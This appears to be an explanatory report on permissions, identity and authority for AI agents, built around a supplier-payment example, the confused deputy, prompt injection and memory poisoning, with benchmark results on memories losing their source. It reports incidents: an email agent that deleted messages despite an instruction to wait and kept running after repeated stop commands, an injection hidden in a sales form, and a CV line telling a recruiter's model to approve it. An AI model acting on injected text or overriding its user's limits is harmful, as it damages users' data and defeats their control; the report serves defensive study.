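# Permissions, identity and authority for AI agents: why access to memory and live data does not confer the right to act

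## What access, permission and authority mean for an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, which are ordinary programs that search a mailbox, query a database, send a message or move money. Companies connect agents to the same systems their employees use, and each connection raises the old security question of who is asking to delete a file or pay a bill, and whether they have the right to do so. Researchers developed most of the vocabulary for this question in the 1970s and 1980s, while working on computers that many people shared, and it still applies. The programs making requests then followed fixed code, whereas an agent chooses its next step by reading text, some of it written by strangers.

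Suppose a manufacturer's accounts office uses an agent to pay suppliers. The agent has a memory of earlier work, can read the live invoice ledger, and can call a payment tool. In March, an email sent under the name of Norland Packaging, one of the suppliers, gave a new bank account, and the agent stored a one-line note of it. In June, a clerk types "pay the invoices due this week", which include one from Norland for €18,400. The agent has an account number, an amount and a working connection to the bank, but nothing so far settles whether it should make the payment.

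### How a tool call becomes an action

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, describe an agent with a handful of parts. A user's prompt starts the task. The language model picks an action, such as a tool call, and gets back an observation, such as the tool's reply. The pairs pile up into a record they call the trajectory, and this is where live data comes in. Memory holds whatever persists between sessions: standing instructions, user preferences, summaries of past conversations. The ledger and the bank belong to the environment, outside the agent. At step $t$ the agent samples its action as

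$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, \mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}, M_t)$$

where $f$ is the language model, $p$ the prompt, $\mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}$ the trajectory so far and $M_t$ the memory. To judge whether that action is allowed, Siu and colleagues need a longer list, the execution context:

$$C_t = (p, \mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}, M_t, E_t, S_{auth,t}, G)$$

Here $E_t$ is the state of the environment, $S_{auth,t}$ is the set of users and system processes whose identity the system has verified at that moment, and $G$ is a graph of who may access what. None of these three terms appears in the first formula. A developer can describe the rules in the prompt, but then they are more text for the model to weigh. So even if a model made the best possible choice from its input, that would not establish that the action is allowed.

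The first formula also omits credentials, which the model never handles in many designs. The developer's host program shows the model a description of each tool. The model writes a structured request, such as `pay(account, amount)`, which is still only text. No money moves until the host program parses the request, attaches a credential (a key or token that the bank accepts as proof of identity or permission) and sends it.

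*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, builds its whole analysis around the moment when the model has proposed an action and another part of the system has to decide whether it goes ahead. The review counts reads as well as writes, since an agent can look up private data with one permitted call and send it out with another. Many agent frameworks have no component that makes this decision, and the host program runs whatever call the model writes.

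### Access, permission and authority

Access is the technical ability to reach a resource. The host program has access to the bank because it holds a working key. Permission is a rule, enforced by a system, that allows a principal to perform a given operation on a given resource. A principal is any person, organisation, agent or service whose identity and rights count in deciding whether to allow the operation. Authority is the right to act, given by someone entitled to give it.

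*Basic Principles of Information Protection*, the opening part of Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), gives an example that helps distinguish access, permission and authority. An airline lets a reservation agent make and cancel bookings for people whose names he can supply. It may not want him to print a full list of reservations, so that a police request for a passenger list goes to the right level of management. He may well have access to the whole list through his terminal, but a rule in the software denies him permission to print it. The authority to decide whether the police should have the list belongs to a manager. Someone can also have authority without access. A finance director, for example, may have every right to approve a payment but no login at the bank.

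Authentication and authorization need to be kept separate for a similar reason. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines authentication as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorization as granting a principal access. When the manufacturer's agent calls the bank, the bank can correctly verify that the key belongs to the manufacturer, but it can't learn from this whether anyone wanted Norland paid at this account. As Surapani and colleagues put it, an agent may hold a valid token and still lack the delegated authority for a specific request.

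Specialists in capability security, a branch of the field discussed below, use "authority" differently, to mean the effects one can cause, including through other programs. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposed formal definitions of both "permission" and "authority". When Nicol (2026), in *Permity*, proposed on the specialists' mailing list to merge the two into a single word, Alan Karp answered with the example of a web server. Only the server and its administrator have permission to read the file that holds the home page, but the server shows the file's contents to anyone who asks for the page. In Karp's terms, a visitor has the authority to see what is in the file without having permission to read it. An analysis of permissions alone would miss this and suggest that the file is a safe place for secrets.

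That usage reflects a real problem for agents. Suppose the invoice agent could not pay anybody and had permission only to add rows to a queue. If another program makes the payments in the queue every night, the agent can move money, and no list of its permissions would show this. Still, in a company's own rules, authority is a right that somebody gives, and "authority" has that meaning from here on, except in the fixed term "ambient authority". This report uses "effects an agent can cause" for the capability writers' notion.

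### Least privilege and complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight design principles for protection mechanisms, and writers on agents return to two of them constantly.

Least privilege is the rule that every program and user should have only the privileges their job requires. It limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens the investigation afterwards, because fewer programs could have misused any given privilege. The rule is hard to apply to agents because their appeal is that nobody has to specify a task's steps in advance. Surapani and colleagues observe that this flexibility tempts developers to grant a broad set of tools and credentials at the start.

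Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. According to *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, the system therefore needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and designers should be sceptical of any proposal to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. An agent takes that risk if it stores "the clerk approved this supplier" in its memory and relies on it three months later.

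Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's other principles matter for the invoice case. The first is to refuse access by default and specify when to allow it, rather than when to deny it. They reasoned that a faulty rule for granting access turns away a legitimate user, who complains, while a faulty rule for blocking access lets the wrong people in, and normal use may never reveal the mistake. The second is to favour mechanisms that need two keys, held by different people or programs, as with a bank's safe-deposit box. Companies use the same idea when they require a second signature on large payments.

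### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

A program can stay within its permissions and still do something that nobody with the authority to decide would have allowed. The standard example comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a true or nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory named SYSX. A customer who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. Later the staff extended the compiler to collect statistics on language feature use and write them to a file named STAT in the same directory. Customers had no right to write in SYSX, so the staff gave the compiler a special permission, the "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory. The directory also held the company's billing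 records, in a file named BILL.

Then a customer who had come across the name BILL gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler sent the operating system a request to open BILL for writing. The operating system opened the file because the compiler had its license, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds that none works. The compiler cannot refuse files in other directories, because customers have good reasons to name them. It cannot refuse everything in SYSX, because someone with legitimate access might want the output there. A check for the name BILL would protect only one of several sensitive files, and the staff would have to revise the compiler whenever they added another. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until somebody added the license elsewhere, for a different purpose.

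He attributes the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources. It had one set of rights from the customer who ran it and another from its license. It was supposed to use the license to write statistics and the customer's rights to write debugging output, but it had no way to specify which it was using. Tymshare added a system call that let a program switch between the two sets. Some applications soon needed more than two, and things other than files also needed protection.

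This is a confused deputy, a program with legitimate permissions that is led into using them for someone not entitled to them. Ambient authority makes this likely. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines it as authority that its user exercises without selecting it, and compares it to a world without keys, where doors open automatically for the people allowed through. Ordinary Unix file permissions work like this. A program names a file, and whether the request succeeds depends on who is running the program, not on a credential the program chooses. An agent is in much the same position when the model names the thing to act on and the host program automatically attaches one powerful key to every call.

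The alternative is a capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary describes as an unforgeable ticket proving that whoever presents it may have access to the object it names. A capability therefore both identifies a resource and carries the right to use it. In Hardy's repaired design, the compiler holds one capability for the statistics file, and the customer hands over another for the debugging output. A customer who knows the name BILL but has no capability for that file cannot direct the debugging output to it.

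The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview* recommends the same approach for agents, in which the reference that identifies a resource also carries the right to use it. For the invoice agent, this could mean a payment tool that accepts tokens instead of account numbers. The accounts office would issue a token for each supplier whose details it had checked, and the token would both identify the account and carry the right to pay it. The agent could not use the tool to pay an account number copied from an email.

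Researchers disagree somewhat about how much this helps. Surapani and colleagues write that the confused deputy problem cannot arise under a strict capability discipline, though they found no agent framework that enforces one from end to end. Miller and colleagues claim less for their own proposal. They say it eliminates one common kind of confusion, in which somebody names a resource they have no right to. Removing ambient authority makes the other kinds avoidable, provided that the program keeps track of what each capability is for. A compiler can do that reliably, but an agent holding tokens for forty suppliers could still pay the wrong one, or pay the right one twice, if something it reads leads it to.

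### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in the data an agent reads that the model takes as an instruction. In the indirect form, the attacker writes something that the system will later process, without accessing the system directly. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview.

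The comparison in the title is with an old attack on databases, in which a visitor types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's input separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that anyone will ever fix the problem completely. He advises setting hard limits, enforced outside the model, on what the system can do, and estimating the possible harm by imagining that the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools.

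Surapani and colleagues describe how this would happen in an inbox of invoices. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices, but one message contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes that request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the task was only to read. The second agent has a valid credential and makes the payment. The bank authenticates the caller correctly but cannot tell that a stranger's email prompted the payment. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) goes further, treating every agent that acts for a chain of delegators as a potential confused deputy.

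The Norland email is a harder case than the hidden line in the CV because nothing about it needs to look like an attack. Suppliers do change banks and announce it by email. Siu and colleagues argue that no definition of prompt injection can rest on the text alone, since the same words may be a proper request from one sender and an attack from another. They define an indirect injection as a case where the agent follows an instruction from an unauthorized source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. But the clerk did ask for Norland's invoice to be paid, and only the destination may be wrong. A check on whether the action serves the task would probably let the payment through unless it also included an independent way to verify whose account it was.

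David C relays a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, an agent that had just read an outsider's email could not make payments. But the invoice agent read its email in March, and by June it has only its own note. The rule would have to keep applying to that note in memory, because an agent can easily give stored text more authority than its author had.

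### What the payment still needs

The invoice case has the same structure as the case of Hardy's compiler. The email supplies a name, here the account number, and the company's bank key gives the agent the power to act on it. The agent combines the two, much as the compiler did with BILL.

In June the agent's memory holds the fact that an email gave a new account for Norland, which is not the same as the fact that Norland has one. The ledger shows an unpaid invoice for €18,400, due on Friday. The agent can reach the mailbox, the ledger and the payment tool, and the key behind the tool will pay any account up to €50,000. For the payment to be authorised, all of this would also have to be true:

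- The account belongs to Norland, and whoever sent the email could speak for Norland.
- Someone whose job includes changing supplier details has accepted the change.
- The company owes the money, and whoever approves invoices has approved this one.
- The clerk has the right to order a payment of this size.
- The company lets the agent make payments for the clerk, and the clerk's request covers this one.
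- None of these rights has lapsed by the time the call goes out.

Better memory or fresher data could help an agent establish whose account it is or whether the goods arrived. But most items on the list are decisions, which are valid only if someone entitled to make them has done so.

Working out who that is requires a list of the principals involved. Surapani and colleagues arrange them in five layers, numbered from the person at the start of the task to the software at the end.

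| Layer | Principal | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human user, the source of legitimate authority | The clerk |
| 1 | Operator, the organisation that configures the agent, sets policy and supplies credentials | The manufacturer |
| 2 | Main agent, which interprets the task and picks the tools | The invoice agent |
| 3 | Sub-agents, which the main agent starts for parts of the job | Perhaps one that matches invoices to orders |
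| 4 | Tools, meaning the services that carry out each operation | The mailbox, the ledger, the payment service |

The user and the operator can each limit the other. A clerk may ask for something that company policy forbids, and the company may connect the agent to tools that this clerk has no right to use. Tools are on the list because they carry out the actions that need authorization and because they bring in text from outside, as the mailbox did in March.

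For that reason, Surapani and colleagues map authority and provenance separately in any such system. The authority map records who holds authority and who passed it to whom, while the provenance map records where each piece of information came from and where it can flow. The March email appears on the provenance map because it comes in through the mailbox, becomes a note in memory, and supplies the account number for a payment in June. Its sender does not appear on the authority map. A genuine supplier may say where it would like its money sent, but the company has never given anyone who can write to its mailbox the right to change where its agent pays.

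## How stored memories come to be treated as permission

The email that reached the accounts office in March had a sender, a date and a request. By June, the agent was working from a line in its memory that read "Norland Packaging's bank account is", followed by the new number. The agent could have stored the same line if the clerk had phoned Norland, checked the account and typed the number into the chat.

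### From the email to the payment

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent that works for months cannot carry every past conversation with it. Many agents use memory consolidation instead, in which a model reads a past interaction and writes short statements that later tasks can retrieve. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, describe the input as a history

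$$H = \langle (x_i, r_i) \rangle_{i=1}^{n}$$

where $x_i$ is a piece of text and $r_i$ is its role. The role is "system" for the developer's standing instructions, "user" for the person, "assistant" for the model's own messages and "tool" for whatever a tool returns. The output is a set of memories $\{m_1, \ldots, m_k\}$, each a sentence or so of ordinary language. Every piece of the input has a role attached, but the output has no role unless the model happens to write it into the sentence.

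In March, the mailbox tool returns Norland's email, so its text enters the history with the role "tool". The consolidating model has instructions to save lasting facts as short sentences. It keeps the account number but leaves out that it came from an email, and no later step can recover that information. The sentence goes into the same store as others that came from the clerk. In June, the clerk asks the agent to pay the week's invoices but doesn't mention any account, so the agent searches its memory for Norland, finds the sentence and copies the number into the payment call.

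Zhan and colleagues call this authority collapse. They give each claim a label $\ell^{*}$ that reflects its source, and write $\Pi(\ell^{*})$ for the set of uses that the label permits. If $\widehat{\Pi}(m)$ is the set of uses that the stored wording implies, a "false authority upgrade" occurs when

$$\widehat{\Pi}(m) \nsubseteq \Pi(\ell^{*})$$

which means that the memory looks fit for some use that its source does not support. They define this in terms of uses because a source can be good enough for one purpose and not another. A calendar tool can establish that an afternoon is free, but not that the user wants to book it.

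This can happen even when the email is honest and the claim is true. Attackers can also exploit the weakness by planting text that an agent will save and act on in a later session. Researchers call this memory poisoning.

### What the note leaves out

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveys research on agents whose behaviour depends on what they have kept from earlier interactions. An agent that runs once a week counts as "always-on" if it carries something over from the week before, which may include credentials, permissions and unfinished tasks as well as memories. The survey describes each stored item by six properties, and the Norland note falls short on all six.

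| Property | What it asks about a stored item | The Norland note |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | What permits it to influence an action? | Nobody entitled to change supplier details has accepted it |
| Scope | Which users, tasks, tools and periods is it for? | Unstated, so any task that involves Norland can use it |
| Mutability | Can it change, expire or be locked? | Another email could replace the number |
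| Provenance | Which source, date and rewriting produced it? | An email in March, which the note doesn't mention |
| Recoverability | Can someone trace and undo what it led to? | Nothing links it to the payments that relied on it |
| Actionability | Is it evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment? | It is evidence, but it reads like a settled fact |

The properties overlap. An item's provenance is often the evidence for its authority, and an item that can directly trigger an action needs stronger guarantees on the other properties than one that only informs an answer. Ding and colleagues write that most memory systems explicitly record only an item's content. They propose a check between writing an item and using it, so that a new memory is quarantined until the system has confirmed that its source is trustworthy and its authority is current. They found that few systems have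 a separate step for this.

Of the 435 works coded, 72 dealt with authority, the fewest for any of the six properties, compared with 160 for mutability and 153 for provenance. On what an agent does with its memory, 269 works dealt with retrieving stored items and only 27 with rolling back those items' effects.

These counts are rough. Two coders' labels for the six properties agreed at a rate of 0.74 on a sample of 236 works, and Ding and colleagues call their figures scoping estimates rather than a census. They probably searched hard enough for work on authority, since they added 171 of the works in rounds that targeted neglected subjects such as authority, deletion and rollback. Because of those additions, the true share may be even lower. The counts also measure what researchers study, and provide little direct evidence of what companies have built.

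Ding and colleagues consider the objection that this neglect is sensible because much of what agents store is disposable and many agents serve a single trusted user, so elaborate controls might cause more trouble than they prevent. They accept this for short-lived state, but not for state that lasts and has consequences. A supplier's bank account clearly falls into the group that needs controls.

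### How often the source disappears

Zhan and colleagues built a benchmark, AuthMem-Bench, to measure authority collapse. They took 50 customer-service conversations from two existing datasets, covering airlines, shops and telecoms, and inserted a short exchange into each. Every exchange has two versions that contain the same claim from different sources. In one version of an example exchange, the user asks about a cancellation policy and mentions that their home city is Asterhaven, an invented place. In the other, the user asks only about the policy, and the tool's reply gives Asterhaven as their home city, citing a third-party report that the user never confirms. The rest of the conversation is the same in both versions, and so is a later task that depends on that detail.

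They did this for seven kinds of claim, which gave 350 pairs. Some claims are outside reports about the user, as with Asterhaven. Others are procedures from an external document that a model might save as a standing rule, or suggestions from the assistant that the model might save as the user's decision.

Seven models from the first half of 2026 then turned the conversations into memories, each under seven different sets of instructions. Zhan and colleagues wrote two of the sets and took the other five from the memory products Mem0 (two versions), LangMem, Graphiti and Letta. They adapted the product instructions to a common format, so the results apply to the instructions and models, not to the products as sold. Another model judged whether each memory had kept its source. When two more models rechecked 8,686 of these judgments, including those most likely to be wrong, the majority vote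 changed only 253.

Authority upgrades occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations of model and instructions. On average, the models upgraded 17.8% of the claims that the user had not authorised. They stored another 8.2% with the source intact and left out the remaining 74.0%.

A low upgrade rate may only mean that a model stored very few claims, since it can't upgrade a claim it didn't store. The one combination with no upgrades, GPT-5.5 with the older Mem0 instructions, stored none of the 350 unauthorised claims. GPT-5.5 also had the lowest average upgrade rate of any model, 5.2%, but it stored only 11.2% of these claims. Across all the combinations, the models removed the limiting source from more than two-thirds of the unauthorised claims they stored.

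The upgrade rate can understate how often models lose the source of the claims they store, because claims they forget don't count as upgrades. One set of instructions, which Zhan and colleagues modelled on Mem0, tells the model not to add information about sources. Another, from LangMem, asks it to add a caveat to anything uncertain or reported. Their upgrade rates were almost the same, at 16.4% and 16.0%. But the models stored about twice as many of the unauthorised claims under the LangMem instructions, and lost the source in 47% of them, compared with 96% under the Mem0-style instructions.

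To test the effect of forgetting directly, Zhan and colleagues also marked the claim in each conversation and told the models to store it. Under otherwise neutral instructions, the upgrade rate rose from 21.6% to 55.8%. When they told the models to preserve who had made each claim and whether the user had endorsed it, the rate fell to 9.9%, although the models still stored more than four-fifths of the unauthorised claims. So most models can keep the source when told to. GPT-5.4 mini still upgraded 29.7% of the claims under these instructions, a high rate for a system that moves money, while Gemini 3.1 Pro upgraded only 0.6%.

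The upgrade rate also depended on the kind of claim. Models upgraded 39.1% of outside reports about the user and 34.2% of external procedures. They upgraded only 2.4% of options that a tool reported as available but the user had not chosen, mainly because they rarely stored them. The Norland email most closely matches the category of working details, such as settings or numbers, that come from an unendorsed source. Models upgraded 16.6% of these overall, but 78% of the ones they stored. An accounts agent has a memory largely to store details like supplier accounts, so the 78% figure is probably the better guide to what would happen to Norland's details.

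### What agents do with a memory that has no source

Losing the source would matter less if agents hesitated to act on memories of unknown origin. Zhan and colleagues examined this in a controlled test, skipping consolidation by writing the memory themselves. They gave it to each of the seven models along with the later task and checked whether the model's first tool call exactly matched the one the memory would lead to. That call was forbidden if the memory's claim came from an unauthorised source and required if it came from the user.

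| What the model was shown | Unauthorised actions | Authorised tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The claim, without its source | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim, with its source in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim, without its source, and a general warning that memory may be unreliable | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The claim, without its source, always with the most restrictive label | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| The claim, without its source, with the correct label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
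| The claim, with its source in words and the correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

In the first row, the source had been removed, so both members of a pair gave the model the same memory and the same task, and no model could have told them apart. The unauthorised-action rate of 50.3% therefore measures how readily models act on an unmarked memory, and it matches the authorised rate because of the design. The general warning and the blanket label were also the same for both members of a pair, so they made the models more cautious but could not help them tell authorised cases from unauthorised ones.

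The row below it is more worrying because the model took the forbidden action 40.5% of the time even though it could read that the claim came from a third-party report or was merely a suggestion. Writing "an email gave this account" in the Norland note would help, but nobody should count on it to stop the payment.

Labels worked much better. AuthMem-Bench has three:

- **Authorized** means that the user stated or endorsed the claim, which can therefore support a fact, preference, decision or instruction.
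- **Attested** means that a source has asserted the claim, but this does not establish what the user wants.
- **Unendorsed** means that the agent may keep the claim as background, but may not use it to fill in a protected detail of an action unless the user approves.

The model received each memory with a label and an explanation of what each label allowed. Correct labels cut unauthorised actions to 5.8% without reducing the number of authorised tasks the models completed. Part of this improvement may come from the explanation, since the models given only the source in words had no equally explicit rule for using it.

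But a label in the model's input is still text. GPT-5.4 mini took the forbidden action in 33.1% of cases when it had the correct label but no wording about the source. The host program didn't stop those calls, but a policy check outside the model could have.

### Saving the label with the memory

In the controlled test, Zhan and colleagues supplied the correct labels. A working system would have to produce its own labels while it still has the original conversation. They tried this in a separate test that began with the conversations and ended with the tool calls.

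Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the memories. A second model, Qwen3.7-Max, read the conversation and picked out the message that established each memory. Ordinary code then looked up that message's role, converted it to one of the three labels and saved the label with the memory. For the later task, Gemini received the labelled memories and chose an action.

Without labels, the agent took the forbidden action in 59 of 350 unauthorised cases (16.9%). With saved labels, it took it in none of them, and it completed 140 of 350 authorised tasks, compared with 139 without labels.

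The starting figure of 16.9% is not comparable with the 50.3% from the controlled test, because it comes from one model, Gemini, instead of seven and includes cases where Gemini never stored the claim. Gemini stored only 139 of the 350 unauthorised claims, and it acted on 42.4% of those when they had no labels.

The result of zero is encouraging but somewhat fragile. The 350 cases all derive from 50 conversations, so the 95% confidence interval extends up to 7.1%. The test used a single run of one pipeline, and Zhan and colleagues had chosen its models because they did well on 70 of the same 350 cases. On another 70 cases, held back for testing, saved labels cut the forbidden actions from 10 to none. The labelling was accurate, with 26 of 4,453 labels too permissive. Zhan and colleagues also assume that an attacker cannot tamper with the memory store, the labels' rules or the record of who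 said what.

The agent also failed at 60% of the authorised tasks, often because it had not stored what the user told it, a problem that labels do not fix.

### The labels need a policy

AuthMem-Bench uses a simple policy that assigns labels by role. Anything from the user is Authorized, anything from the assistant is Attested and anything from a tool is Unendorsed. All the upgrade and unauthorised-action rates above measure departures from this policy, so a different policy would give different numbers. Zhan and colleagues present the labels as a choice for whoever deploys the agent, and suggest, for example, that a trusted tool could have a different label from an untrusted one.

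The accounts office would need to take up that suggestion. Under the benchmark's policy, an account number from the company's own approved supplier records would be Unendorsed because it arrives through a tool, just like a number in a stranger's email. The policy would also give the clerk too much authority, since anything the clerk types is Authorized, even though the company may well have given the job of changing supplier details to someone else. If the clerk pasted Norland's email into the chat, the text would arrive with the role "user" and could be labeled Authorized without anyone checking it. Zhan and colleagues do say that the label only makes a claim eligible for use and does not override other requirements, such as confirmation.

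A better policy for this office would distinguish the supplier records from the mailbox, and the clerk from anyone authorized to change an account. The note from March would then read "An email sent under Norland's name gave a new account; nobody has confirmed it", and would be labelled Unendorsed. When the agent reaches the Norland invoice in June, it should stop and ask someone authorized to change supplier accounts.

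### The instruction that OpenClaw lost

Shortening a conversation can also remove a restriction. This apparently happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, when she connected her email to OpenClaw, an agent that manages inboxes and calendars. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, Yue said she had asked the agent to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox, but on her much larger real inbox the agent began deleting messages without asking.

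Yue said her instruction was lost during compaction. According to OpenClaw's documentation, compaction replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary when a session approaches the limit of what the model can read at once, and keeps the recent messages as they are. The agent evidently still had the request to clean up the inbox in some form, but not the condition attached to it.

Her screenshots show that she asked the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then told it three times in the next three minutes to stop while it kept running commands. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted it and killed the processes.

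The explanation is Yue's own, and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, qualifies its record of the episode with "reportedly". The agent's later claim to remember her instruction is only weak evidence against her explanation. According to the Hindustan Times article *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, Yue asked the agent afterwards whether it remembered being told not to act without approval, and it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Her question had just restated the rule, so a model that had lost the original instruction could easily have given the same answer.

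The lost instruction may explain how the deletions started, but it does not explain why they continued after messages telling the agent to stop. Those messages were recent, and compaction is supposed to leave recent messages alone.

The incident was also exaggerated when it was retold. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, quotes the researcher Kate Crawford telling a conference in Barcelona that the agent had deleted Yue's "entire inbox". In its own message to Yue, the agent mentioned hundreds of emails, some of which it had archived.

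Whatever the exact cause, OpenClaw was technically able to delete Yue's mail from the start. Her restriction was a sentence in a conversation, and no rule in the software enforced it. The manufacturer would be in the same position if the clerk had typed "ask me before paying a new account" in March and relied on the agent's memory, which might keep the account but lose the condition.

After the deletions, OpenClaw's agent told Yue it had saved a new rule in a file named MEMORY.md, requiring it to show her a plan and get her approval before acting. A rule in a file should last longer than one in a chat, but the model still has to read and follow it, and a memory store may keep returning a rule after someone has withdrawn it. Yue had only asked for suggestions, which the agent could have made with a login that let it read her mail but not delete any.

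## What live data access allows and what it leaves undecided

A read-only login would have protected Yue's inbox from deletion, but it would not have determined who else could see her messages or whether text in one of them could change what the agent did next. Read access leaves both questions open even when the data is current.

Before paying Norland, the agent in the accounts office checks the live ledger and finds the old bank account, which conflicts with the note in its memory. It then opens Norland's June invoice, which shows the new account. But the invoice came through the same mailbox as the March email, so it is hardly independent confirmation. Live data has helped the agent find the conflict, but does not give it the right to decide which account is correct.

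### Four permissions in one connection

The agent reaches the ledger through a service account, which is a login that belongs to a program instead of a person. Once a developer has set it up, every query works. That does not settle whether the agent may read a given table, for whom it may read it, whether it may pass on what it finds, or whether it may change anything. These are four separate questions, and it is easy to treat them all as answered because the queries work.

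*The Data Agent Stack*, a newsletter series on agents that query company databases, warns against giving an agent one broad permission to "analyse". It treats running a limited query, querying sensitive data, exporting data, publishing a report, writing to shared memory and changing the data as separate actions, so permission for one does not include the others.

For the invoice agent, permission to change data matters most. If its service account can edit supplier records, the agent could remove the conflict by copying Norland's new account number into the ledger. The ledger would then match the email, and every later check against the ledger would pass.

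### When the person asking has no right to the data

*The Data Agent Stack* gives an example in which an employee asks a data agent a question and gets a good answer, but from a query that reads a customer table the employee has no permission to see. The query returns 42,871 rows, and the chart matches last quarter's report. The database allows the query because it checks only the agent's service account, which has permission.

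Let $R(u)$ be the set of records that employee $u$ may read, and $R(s)$ the set that the service account $s$ may read. The database releases record $x$ if $x \in R(s)$. Some part of the system must also check that $x \in R(u)$, so that the employee doesn't gain new access through the agent.

There are two usual ways to limit an agent to an employee's access rights. The agent can query the database with credentials the employee has delegated to it, or it can keep its service account while a trusted layer checks the employee's rights on every operation. According to *The Data Agent Stack*, OpenAI's in-house data agent lets employees query only the tables they could already open. If they lack access, it tells them so or uses another dataset they may read. A substitute can introduce errors. For example, a weekly summary may cover different customers or leave out refunds, so the agent also needs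 to explain what it used.

The system has to check permissions before the model receives the data. Once a restricted document is in the model's input, it can affect later tool calls, logs and stored memories, and deleting a sentence from the final answer won't undo those effects.

Some agents need to read more than their users are allowed to. An agent that reports a department's average salary has to read the individual salaries. Someone with authority over the data must decide whether the agent can share the average, because the service account's access to the salaries doesn't authorize that.

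### Who else will read the answer

A blog post by Okta, a company that sells identity software, retells a scenario from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body. A chief financial officer adds an agent to a Slack channel, where it works with the officer's credentials. A junior analyst asks it about the third-quarter compensation budget. The agent opens the budget, the compensation plans and the executive salary schedules, then posts a reply that shows everyone in the channel what the chief executive earns.

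Part of the problem is that the agent used the officer's rights to answer the analyst. But checking the rights of the person asking is not always enough. If the officer, who was entitled to see the salary, had asked the same question in the same channel, the answer would still have revealed it to everyone else there.

If $A$ is the set of people who will see the answer, the agent may draw only on

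$$\bigcap_{u \in A} R(u)$$

which is the set of records that every one of them may read. Okta proposes working this out before retrieval and giving the agent a credential that covers nothing more, so that the salary file never reaches the model. Okta sells software for this, but the rule doesn't depend on its product. It can be restrictive, since adding one outside contractor to a channel may leave the agent with almost nothing to say. Membership also changes, and in many chat systems a person who joins next month can scroll back to today's answer.

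Suppose the invoice agent asks about Norland in a channel that includes an outside bookkeeper. It could post both account numbers and the amount due, or a link to the supplier record that only people with ledger access can open. The link lets the agent ask for help without disclosing the details to everyone in the channel.

*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) applies a similar idea to the agent itself. A trusted gateway keeps the protected document and gives the model a reference number and a short summary. The model can use the reference number to plan but not to retrieve the text. In 496 test cases under attack, information leaked in 3.2% with this design and in 94% with an unprotected agent. Both figures come from GPT-4o mini, an old and weak model, so a current model might well leak less without protection. The summary also releases some information, and somebody has to choose what goes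 into it.

### Permissions that are older than the data

Searching every document for each question would be slow, so many systems build an index in advance. They copy the text and the list of people who may read it. If the system makes the copy at time $t_0$ and a request arrives at $t_1$, it checks whether $x \in R_{t_0}(u)$, although the employee's current rights are $R_{t_1}(u)$. Someone who leaves a confidential project on Tuesday may still get answers from its files because the index has Monday's permissions.

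The opposite mistake also occurs, when a new member of the project can't find its documents. People are more likely to notice this mistake, by the same reasoning Saltzer and Schroeder applied to faulty rules.

*The Data Agent Stack* suggests putting a time limit on copied permissions, sending revocations to the index as they happen, and checking the current rules for highly sensitive material. With a one-hour limit, an outdated permission can remain in use for up to an hour. Checking at request time removes most of that gap but requires an extra query to the system that holds the current rules.

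Copying data can also remove its protections. According to Google's documentation for its BigQuery data warehouse, which the newsletter cites, one way of overwriting a table may not preserve the rules about who can see which rows. An agent could therefore run a permitted query, save the result, and leave it open to people who were not allowed to run that query.

Lists of approved destinations go out of date too. In September 2025, the security company Noma Security reported an attack on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for customer-service and sales agents. According to Okta, the system still trusted a web domain whose registration had expired, and someone bought it for $5. Data sent to that domain would pass the destination check.

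### How live data brings in instructions

The Salesforce attack began with an online sales enquiry form that anyone could fill in. The attacker hid instructions in an enquiry. When an employee later asked the agent about that enquiry, the agent carried out both the employee's request and the attacker's instructions. Having up-to-date data did not prevent the attack, because an agent that reads the latest enquiries reads whatever strangers have just written.

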